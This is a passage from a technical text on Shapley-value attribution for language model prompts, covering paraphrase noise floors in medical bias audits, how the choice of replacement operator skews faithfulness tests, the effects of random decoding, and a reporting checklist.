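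The table shows what remained of the targeted effects after comparison with paraphrases.

| Data | Models | Targeted edit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, 919 diagnosis questions | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | Gender swapped | 14.9% of answers flipped, against 14.1% for paraphrases (p = 0.27) |
| MedQA | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 70B | Gender swapped | 7.4% flipped, against 6.0% (p = 0.04) |
| MedPerturb, 100 patient cases | Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | Gender swapped or removed, uncertain or colourful language added | 5 of 120 tests significant |
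| DiscrimEval, 70 decisions about people | Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | Gender, race or age changed | None of 14 contrasts significant |
| Q-Pain, 50 pain cases | GPT-2 Large, Qwen3 8B and 32B | Race changed | No significant bias against Black or Asian patients |
| Bias in Bios, 4,472 biographies | Qwen3, 8B and 32B | Gender swapped | Clear effect in both models |

MedPerturb is the most relevant case here because it had reported that models were sensitive to gender and style. Its three questions were whether patients could manage at home, whether they should visit a clinic, and whether they needed resources such as laboratory tests. Comparing four edits with paraphrases on these questions, using five measures and two models, gave 120 tests. Only five results were significant, all for colourful language in the smaller model. The share of answers about managing at home that flipped was 17 percentage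 points higher with colourful language than with paraphrases. Neither gender edit differed significantly from paraphrasing on any question. Some edits changed answers more than repeated sampling of the same prompt would explain, but not significantly more than paraphrases did.

Yang and colleagues checked that the method could find an effect by swapping the patient's gender and then asking "Is this patient male?" The answer flipped in 87% of cases for the 8B model and 96% for the 70B model. Making the patient one year older instead had almost no effect on the answer. The method can therefore distinguish an obvious effect from an obvious non-effect, but these checks don't cover less obvious cases.

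In Bias in Bios, the models had to decide whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. Since the log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20, this rarely changed the answer. For Qwen3-32B, gender swaps flipped the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did. The bias was small but consistent in direction, and it was easy to detect with a regression on the direction of the swap.

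That result shows how much the comparison depends on whether d is signed. Suppose paraphrases raise the log-odds by 1 in half of the cases and lower them by 1 in the rest, while a change of race raises them by 0.5 every time. An unsigned measure puts race below the floor because each paraphrase causes a larger change, but race has the larger average effect because the paraphrases cancel out. In DiscrimEval, describing a person as Black raised the 70B model's log-odds of a favourable answer by 1.00 on average, but the significance tests used only unsigned measures, so they don't show whether the demographic shift was more systematic than the effect of rewording.

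The main MedQA comparison comes from the 8B model. For the 70B model, the gender swap flipped more answers than the paraphrases did, though only by 1.4 percentage points. The similar 8B rates, 14.9% and 14.1%, also do not mean that the same questions flipped for the same reasons.

### A noise floor for Shapley credit

The same comparison can be applied to a prompt's players. First compute the credit φᵢ of each player with the chosen replacement operator, such as deletion. Then repeat the calculation with meaning-preserving rewordings in place of the absent players, using K different sets of rewordings. Call the credit from the kth set ψᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾. These credits show how large a value can arise from wording alone, and a simple comparison is

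p = (1 + number of sets with |ψᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾| ≥ |φᵢ|) / (K + 1)

A small p means that rewordings rarely produce so large a credit. With 19 sets, the lowest possible p is 0.05.

The film review has only one set of rewordings so far. The credit for "not" is 0.475 under deletion and 0.015 under rewording, and further sets are unlikely to reverse that difference. For "good", the sizes of the credits are 0.075 and 0.045. Another set might well give a rewording credit larger than 0.075, so the result for "good" is tentative.

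Computing the floor takes many extra prompts when there are many players. With 200 orders of 20 players, 19 sets add almost 80,000 prompts. Testing 20 players also makes a false alarm likely, and correcting for this by dividing the 0.05 threshold by 20 requires at least 399 sets. For five paragraphs, 19 sets add only 589 prompts, and writing the paraphrases is a larger part of the work.

Matching the size of the edits is harder for Shapley coalitions than for a single gender swap. On average, a coalition lacks half of the players, so a comparable paraphrase has to change about half of the text and still keep its meaning. When Yang and colleagues had a target of at most 5% of the tokens, 153 of 157 paraphrases came within half a percentage point of it. When the target was above 20%, only 43 of 196 did, and the rest changed too little. Many of the misses were small, but paraphrases that change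 too little make the floor too low.

A paraphrase that alters the meaning has the opposite effect. "Not great" is arguably milder than "not good", so some of the 0.045 for "good" may come from the change in meaning. In a medical case, a slight rewording can change how reliable the patient sounds. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and interpret their null results as a failure to distinguish the edit from paraphrasing, rather than as proof that the edit had no effect.

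A credit above the floor doesn't have to come from the player's content either. Paraphrases are fluent, but deletion can leave a fragment such as "The film was not". If the broken sentence itself changes the model's output, the deletion credit may far exceed every rewording credit, so the floor does not guard against missingness bias. The comparison is cleaner when the operator being tested also produces fluent text, such as a stated alternative or an infill.

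The result also depends on which harmless edit sets the floor. On the question about managing at home, colourful language changed the 8B model's answers 26 percentage points more often than the irrelevant sentence did, and 17 points more often than the paraphrases did. Uncertain language had significant effects against the irrelevant sentence but none against the paraphrases. The paraphrases are the fairer comparison because the irrelevant sentence changed far fewer tokens. Anyone who reports a floor should state how they set it.

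### When the wording is the thing to measure

Calling these effects noise assumes that the user cares only about content. Many researchers have studied sensitivity to meaning-preserving changes as a problem in its own right. If rewording one sentence of a medical question changes 14.1% of a model's diagnoses, a patient has reason to worry. Finding that a gender swap changes no more diagnoses than the rewording is reassuring only about the effect of gender.

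Wording may also differ between groups. Some patients write "I think" and "maybe" more often than others, and if a model is more likely to send them home as a result, they get worse care because of how they write. Subtracting the effect of a paraphrase would then remove part of the harm that an auditor wants to find. "Maybe" may also be more than wording, since a doctor might reasonably treat a doubtful report of a symptom differently from a confident one.

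Credits from rewording are also useful in practice. In the film review, they show that replacing "good" with "great" matters more than replacing "not" with "hardly". In a long system prompt, they could help a developer find the instructions whose phrasing most affects the output and try several versions of those first. A low credit would not be a reason to delete an instruction, because it measures only the effect of rewording it.

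## Testing whether the credit is reliable

Two replacement operators can give different credits for the same prompt even when both calculations are correct. We can use a test to choose between them only if its result depends on which replacement suits the user's question, and the results of several popular tests don't depend on this.

### A correct total

Take the players in any order and write Sₖ for the set of the first k. The marginal contributions add up to

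[v(S₁) − v(S₀)] + [v(S₂) − v(S₁)] + … + [v(Sₙ) − v(Sₙ₋₁)] = v(Sₙ) − v(S₀)

The intermediate scores cancel, so the credits add up to v(all) − v(none) for every order. The Shapley values are averages over the orders, so they have the same total. This is true however v was produced. The film review illustrates this with the invented scores from earlier sections.

| Operator | v(all) − v(none) | Credit for "not" | Credit for "good" |
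|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.40 | 0.475 | −0.075 |
| Fixed filler | 0.35 | 0.45 | −0.10 |
| Sampled infill | 0.45 | 0.60 | −0.15 |
| Rewording | 0.06 | 0.015 | 0.045 |
| Reversal | −0.07 | 0.10 | −0.17 |

All five rows pass the check, including the rewording row, where the word that decides the label gets almost nothing.

The same algebra applies to the method in *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which divides credit between the image and the text given to a vision-language model. The method replaces one or both with padding embeddings and measures the fall D in the response's log-probability. The image's Shapley value is ½(D_image + D_both − D_text), and the text's is ½(D_text + D_both − D_image). The two values add up to D_both however the model reacts to padding.

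A correct total doesn't show that enough orders were sampled, because a single order already gives the exact total. Sarpong and Commey therefore call checking the total trivial for methods that satisfy efficiency by design. The check can still reveal programming errors and methods that compute a different average, such as TokenSHAP.

Attributions that add up to the wrong total may still produce a useful ranking. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) describes attributions for a mixture-of-experts model that failed to add up. Their ranking still beat random rankings on 91% of targets in a deletion test and 78% in an insertion test, although beating a random ranking is only weak evidence of usefulness.

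### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test works as follows:

1. Rank the players from highest to lowest credit.
2. Replace the top player, using whatever operator the test prescribes, and score the prompt.
3. Replace the next player as well, and continue until none remain.
4. Plot the scores and measure the area under the curve. A smaller area means that the score fell sooner, which counts as better.

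An insertion test starts with every player replaced and restores them in ranked order, highest first, so a larger area under the score curve is better. Long prompts need larger steps, with several players changed at once. *DeltaTrace* (2026), for example, records 21 scores over 20 deletion steps.

Each of the two tests needs its own replacement operator. Suppose a prompt contains two sentences, A and B, and scores 0.90 in full and 0.20 with both replaced, whether the replacement is deletion or a filler. The scores with only one sentence replaced differ between deletion and the filler.

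| Operator | Score without A | Score without B | Credit for A | Credit for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Filler | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Deletion credits rank A first, and filler credits rank B first. When the test deletes text, the deletion credits score better, with an area of 0.425 against 0.575 (lower is better). When the test inserts filler, the filler credits score better, with an area of 0.475 against 0.625.

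With two players, a Shapley ranking always wins a test that uses its own operator, apart from ties. The difference between the two Shapley values equals v(A) − v(B), so removing the player with more credit leaves the lower score. With more players, the ranking can lose such a test, because the test curve follows one path through the coalitions while the credits average over all paths. But the ranking still comes from the same kind of scores as the test, which gives it an advantage unrelated to the operator's merits. Pham and colleagues found this pattern when they tested deletion against infilling with BERT.

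The operator also matters when no method has this advantage. *ICE* (2026) tested attributions based on attention and gradients, which don't come from replacing text. For a Llama 3.2 model on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the attention-based attributions had a win rate of 86.4% when the test deleted text, but 42.6% when it filled the gaps with retrieved text. On long film reviews, a Llama 3.2 model's rate was instead higher under retrieval (91.8%) than under deletion (71.3%), probably because deleting most of a long review leaves badly damaged text, while retrieved text keeps the usual length.

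### Changing the filler in a benchmark

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few benchmarks that repeat the whole test with another replacement. Its three Scopes are gradient methods, not Shapley values. Each Scope measures how strongly a small change in a token's embedding would affect one word's logit (Semantic), the whole distribution over next words (Fisher) or the model's confidence (Temperature).

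The benchmark tested six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. One dataset, LAMBADA, asks for the last word of a story passage, and the other pairs German sentences with English translations. The test replaced the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and averaged the fall in the correct word's log-probability. With zero vectors, the best Scope significantly beat the best older method in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

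The researchers then used each model family's padding embedding instead of zeros and kept the padded positions visible to the model. A Scope had the highest or joint highest average in all 12 combinations. The order of the methods hardly changed on the Llama and Qwen models but did change on the Gemma models, as the table shows for two of the four Gemma combinations. The numbers are average falls in log-probability, so higher is better.

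| Method | Gemma 1B, LAMBADA, zeros | Same, padding | Gemma 4B, translation, zeros | Same, padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 | 0.81 | 1.34 | 0.42 |
| Input × Gradient | 1.56 | 0.80 | 1.17 | 0.43 |
| Semantic Scope | 1.64 | 0.80 | 1.06 | 0.42 |
| Temperature Scope | 1.66 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| Fisher Scope | 1.67 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.46 |

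On LAMBADA, padding removed nearly all the differences between the five methods. Integrated Gradients went from a distant last to joint first, but a gap of 0.01 is no larger than the standard error, so the padding test can't separate these methods for this model.

The translation result is more troubling. With zeros as the filler, Integrated Gradients came first of the five methods and the Temperature Scope came last, but with padding, the Temperature Scope came first and Integrated Gradients joint last. With zeros, Integrated Gradients had led the best Scope by 0.145 (95% interval 0.112 to 0.178, p-value about 10⁻¹⁷). That interval accounts for variation between passages but not for the change of filler, which reversed the result.

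Integrated Gradients starts from an all-zero baseline, so the zero test may have favoured it on the translations. That can't be the whole explanation, since the method did badly in the zero test on LAMBADA. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues conclude that the advantage of their Scopes over older methods holds up when the filler changes. The results support this for Llama and Qwen, but on Gemma changing the filler altered the size of the advantage and once reversed it.

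### Other measures of faithfulness

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* compares its own score with five other methods on six models and seven prompts. The rivals are Input × Gradient, a gradient-based approximation to Shapley values, LIME, occlusion and ReAGent. Besides a deletion curve, it uses three measures:

- Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when the test removes the k highest-ranked tokens. Higher is better.
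- Sufficiency is the fall when the test keeps only those k tokens. Lower is better.
- Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change that the credits predict for a random removal and the actual change. Lower is better.

The paper's score did about as well as the others or better in most cases. The paper also warns that results depend on how the test removes tokens and advises comparing methods under identical removals. Identical removals don't make this test neutral, because it replaces tokens, and both probabilistic attribution and ReAGent derive their credit from replacing tokens.

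Infidelity has another problem as a test of Shapley values, because exact values can fail it even when it removes words with the same operator used to calculate them. In the film review with deletion, the credits predict falls of 0.475 for removing "not", −0.075 for removing "good" and 0.40 for removing both. The actual falls are 0.85, 0.30 and 0.40. If all three removals are equally likely, the infidelity is about 0.094. Credits of 0.60 and 0.05 would reduce it to 0.0625, but they sum to 0.65, so they can't be Shapley values for any v with a total of 0.40. The error comes from the strong interaction between the two words, which one number per word can't express.

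Retraining the model after each removal avoids unfamiliar inputs, and Sarpong and Commey consider it one of the more defensible tests. However, it measures what a new model can learn from the remaining text. In the example of two features that are always equal, the original model uses only X1, but a model retrained without X1 would do just as well using X2. The test would suggest that X1 was unimportant.

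They also point out that measures of faithfulness often correlate weakly, so a method at the top of one ranking may be at the bottom of another. They recommend using several measures and reporting where they disagree. That is sensible, but if the measures all use the same replacement operator, they will all have its bias.

### Agreement with people

Many benchmarks compare the attribution with the words people highlighted as justifying a label. This measures plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. It does not measure faithfulness, which is how well the explanation agrees with what drives the model's output.

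Suppose most of the negative reviews in a classifier's training data came from one website, and each text ends with the site's name. The classifier learns to rely on the name. Given "The film was not good" followed by that name, people will highlight "not good". An attribution that credits "not good" will match their highlights perfectly even though the classifier relied on the site's name, and an attribution that correctly credits the name will look like a mistake.

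Agreement with human highlights and faithfulness coincide only if the model relies on the evidence that people would use, and attribution is often used to find out whether it does. High agreement, such as LIME-LLM achieved, therefore can't establish that an operator is faithful. Low agreement doesn't show that it is unfaithful either, because methods that do well on measures of faithfulness often miss the words people mark as evidence, according to Sarpong and Commey.

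Plausibility still matters for communicating with users, but it is a poor way to choose between operators because an infiller's own knowledge can raise it, as may have happened with LIME-LLM.

The random-weights check described earlier is better because it can expose a method that mostly ignores the model. Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because nearly any method that uses the model's scores will give different credits when those scores change.

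### Tests with a known answer

A tester can check the credit against a dependency planted in the model. Sarpong and Commey recommend that researchers testing text classifiers add a known verbal shortcut to the training data, confirm that the trained model uses it, and check whether the attribution ranks it near the top. The confirmation is essential because a model may not use the shortcut even when it is available.

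A prompt-based test requires no training. One can insert "The locker code is 7319" among nine unrelated sentences and ask the model for the code. If changing the number to 4402 changes the answer to 4402, the model depends on that sentence, and the sentence should get nearly all the credit.

This test is easy for infilling because nothing else in the prompt implies the number. A fair comparison should also include cases likely to be difficult for each operator. For infilling, the planted sentence could be the instruction to answer in French from the earlier example, which can be inferred from the sample answers. For deletion, it could introduce a person whom later sentences call "she". An irrelevant sentence is useful with any operator, since a large credit for it would suggest that the credit is unreliable. Li and colleagues' artificial skills, which include redundant and complementary pairs,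 extend the idea to combinations of instructions.

Another option is to replace the language model with a program whose rule is known. Let the program output 1 if a message contains the word "urgent" and 0 otherwise, and let the players be "urgent" and "immediately". Under deletion, "urgent" gets a credit of 1 and "immediately" gets 0. Suppose an infiller restores "urgent" 60% of the time when it sees "immediately" and 10% of the time when it sees neither word. Then v is 1 with "urgent" present, 0.6 with only "immediately", and 0.1 with neither, so the credits are

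φ(urgent) = (0.9 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.65

φ(immediately) = (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.25

The program never looks for "immediately", so all of the 0.25 comes from the infiller. Supporters of the observational value would still call that credit correct. Knowing the rule therefore lets us see what an operator adds, but we can't use it to decide between the interventional and observational definitions.

A simple program also doesn't react to broken grammar or visible gaps, so it can't reveal missingness bias, though it can reveal when an infiller restores what was removed. A language model with a planted dependency is a better test for missingness bias.

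### Predicting the edit a user will make

The most useful test depends on what the user will do with the credit. A developer who plans to shorten a system prompt, for example, can make several cuts, run each shortened prompt, and compare the drop in score with the predicted drop, which is the sum of the credits of the removed players.

Suppose there are three planned cuts, each removing several paragraphs, with these invented results:

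| Cut | Actual fall | Predicted with deletion | Predicted with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Tone instructions | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Refund policy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

The average error is about 0.03 for deletion and 0.09 for the filler, so deletion credits are the better guide here. They have an advantage because the test also deletes text, but in this case that is a good reason to prefer them, since the developer plans to delete the text. If the developer planned to swap one refund policy for another, the test should swap policies, and credits based on stated alternatives would probably do better.

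Large errors under the right operator suggest that the players interact strongly, as "not" and "good" do, and that the credits should only guide the choice of edits to test.

The test cuts should not be among the prompts used to compute the credits. With only a few players this is impossible, because an exact calculation has already scored every combination, and the developer can look up the effect of any cut in those scores. The developer can then test the credits independently on new tasks or user questions.

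### Comparing Shapley values under several operators

A simple experiment would compute Shapley values for one language model under deletion, a filler and infilling, and report how well the three rankings of the players agree. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have reported this. Mohammadi reported the combined share of four values under several replacements, and Li and colleagues compared credits under padding and deletion for one skill, but neither result shows how well the full rankings agree.

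*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) computes Shapley values for BERT classifiers with random and with conditional replacements, then compares the two in a deletion test. Random replacements did better on three datasets. On two others, conditional replacements could beat random ones, but only when they were also reweighted by the model's uncertainty, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the replacement. The deletion test also doesn't measure rank agreement, because two rankings can do equally well for different reasons.

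The same paper reports identical results for RoBERTa with padding and with deletion. This may only mean that the software hides padding from the model, which would make padding equivalent to deletion. Agreement between two operators is little evidence that the credit is reliable unless they produce different inputs.

Spearman's rank correlation is a convenient summary. If dᵢ is the difference between player i's two ranks, and there are no ties, it is

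ρ = 1 − 6·Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose deletion ranks five paragraphs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and a filler ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences sum to 4, so Spearman's ρ is 0.8. Whether this is low depends on how noisy the credits are. If two runs with deletion also give a ρ of only 0.8, the filler may have made no difference.

Comparisons between unrelated methods can't fill this gap. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation was below 0.5, but those methods compute different quantities. Before calling a disagreement substantive, they check that both methods use the same score and players, compare the value functions and baselines, and estimate the approximation error of each. The same procedure can be used to compare operators if everything else stays fixed.

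### Which axioms survive random decoding

A chat model normally picks each token at random from its predicted distribution, so the same prompt can get different answers and different scores. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, worked out what this does to the Shapley axioms under four schemes:

- Redrawing generates a new answer every time the calculation needs a coalition.
- Caching generates one answer for each coalition and reuses its score.
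- A sliding window computes Shapley values for a few neighbouring players at a time, keeps everything outside the window in the prompt, and averages over windows.
- Leave-one-out removes each player once.

| Scheme | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Caching | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sliding window | No | No | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes |

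Redrawing breaks efficiency because the terms in the telescoping sum no longer cancel. The score of S₁ appears once as the end of one step and once as the start of the next, and the two draws can differ. If repeated scores for one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.10, and an order of ten players redraws every score, the sum of the leftover terms has a standard deviation of 0.10·√18, or about 0.42. The leftover terms average zero, so efficiency still holds for the expected scores.

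The sliding window changes the game. Naudot and colleagues prove this with a four-player example in which v is 1 for {a, b} and {b, c}, 2 for all four players, and 0 otherwise. Players a and c are interchangeable, so they should get equal credit. The paper's published credits appear to have been calculated with the players outside the window left out of the prompt. Following the stated algorithm instead gives credits of 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.5 for a, b, c and d. These credits still support the conclusion, because they sum to 3.25 rather than 2 and a gets more than c.

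Even where the table has "yes" for the null player and every other axiom, an irrelevant sentence can get positive or negative credit. The proof shows that a player gets zero credit if adding it never changes the observed scores, but under random decoding, an irrelevant sentence will almost always change some of them by chance. Caching doesn't prevent this, because the prompts with and without the sentence are different coalitions and get separate draws.

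Naudot and colleagues also tested the schemes on GPT-4.1 mini at a low temperature of 0.2. Each prompt listed a patient's symptoms, which were the players, and asked for the most likely disease. An answer's score was the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the answer to the full list. They treated the Shapley values from redrawing as the gold standard and measured how closely the other credits matched them.

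Caching matched most consistently as the number of symptoms changed. Leave-one-out fluctuated a good deal, and a window of three players fell between the two. Running time grew exponentially for the two full calculations, redrawing and caching, and roughly linearly for leave-one-out and the window. For ten players, redrawing needs 10,240 answers and caching needs 1,024.

The gold standard in this experiment is noisy, so part of any mismatch is due to chance. Comparing two independent redrawn calculations would show the best agreement one could expect. The experiment used only one model and one kind of prompt, which suits its stated purpose of illustrating the theory.

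Scores based on similarity can overstate the value of the full prompt. If the original answer is compared with itself, v(all) is 1 by construction, but fresh answers to the same prompt might have an average similarity of only 0.92. The difference of 0.08 is then included in the total credit, and each of eight players gets an extra 0.01 regardless of its effect on the answer. Scoring several fresh answers to the full prompt removes this excess.

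### A standard error larger than the credit

Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens as players, repeated scores for the same prompt have a standard deviation of 0.10, and one token has an estimated credit of 0.02. The estimate comes from 50 random orders, with a new answer generated for every prompt.

Each marginal contribution is the difference between two random scores, which gives it a variance of 0.01 + 0.01. Suppose the token's real effect also varies between orders with a standard deviation of 0.10, which adds another 0.01. The standard error is then

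√(0.03 / 50) ≈ 0.024

The standard error is larger than the credit. A 95% interval for the credit runs from about −0.03 to 0.07, so the data don't show whether the token raises or lowers the score. Reducing the standard error to 0.005 would require 1,200 orders and up to 25,200 answers.

Caching limits how far extra orders can help. Even if someone scored all 2²⁰ coalitions once each, the standard error from random decoding would be

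√( (2σ² / n²) · Σ 1/C(n−1, s) ) ≈ 0.010

where σ is 0.10, n is 20, and s runs from 0 to 19. Nearly all of this comes from four prompts: the full prompt, the one with no players, the one with only this token, and the one without it. Each has a weight of 1/20, while the others have far less. For all 20 tokens there are 42 prompts of these kinds. Generating ten answers for each of them would reduce the standard error of the complete calculation to about 0.004, which is a much better use of the budget than repeating every coalition.

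Another remedy is to score a fixed answer by its log-probability, which involves no random decoding. Scores can still differ slightly between runs because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, as *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* notes.

For models that return only text, *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* compares sets of answers instead of single ones. It samples repeatedly from the original prompt, replaces a token with one of its nearest neighbours, and samples again. It then tests whether the new answers differ from the original ones more than the original ones differ from each other. The test gives each token an effect size and a p-value.

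The procedure isn't a Shapley calculation, but the same comparison can show which changes in a coalition's answers exceed chance. As with PIZZA's nearest-token replacements, a low result may only mean that the substitute was too similar. The final p-value for a token is also an average of p-values over several neighbours, so it isn't a p-value in the usual sense and works better as a guide to which tokens to examine than as a formal test. The paraphrase noise floor measures variation caused by wording rather than by repeated sampling.

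### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for attribution studies. For Shapley values of a prompt, its main points fit into the following procedure:

1. State the question, including the decision that the credits should inform. "Which paragraph can we delete?" and "Which policy should we choose?" need different operators.
2. Define the players and list the text that stays in every prompt. Say whether the published credits are signed, absolute or normalised.
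3. Name the model version and the score. If the score depends on generated answers, give the temperature and the other decoding settings.
4. Describe the operator exactly, including any filler, the instructions to an infiller, and whether neighbouring gaps merge. Name the value function it is meant to estimate.
5. Give the reference distribution, meaning where the replacements come from and how many there are for each coalition. Report v(none) and show the prompt behind it.
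6. Report the number of orders, the number of answers for each prompt, the random seeds and any caching. Give a standard error for every credit.
7. Repeat the calculation under a second operator that could also answer the question. Report both sets of credits, their rank correlation, and the correlation between two runs of the same operator.

The checklist also includes a sanity check, such as a test with random weights, at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability, and a list of known failure modes that may apply. None of its ten items requires a second replacement operator. Adding one roughly doubles the computation, but without it a reader can't tell how much of the ranking depends on the replacement.
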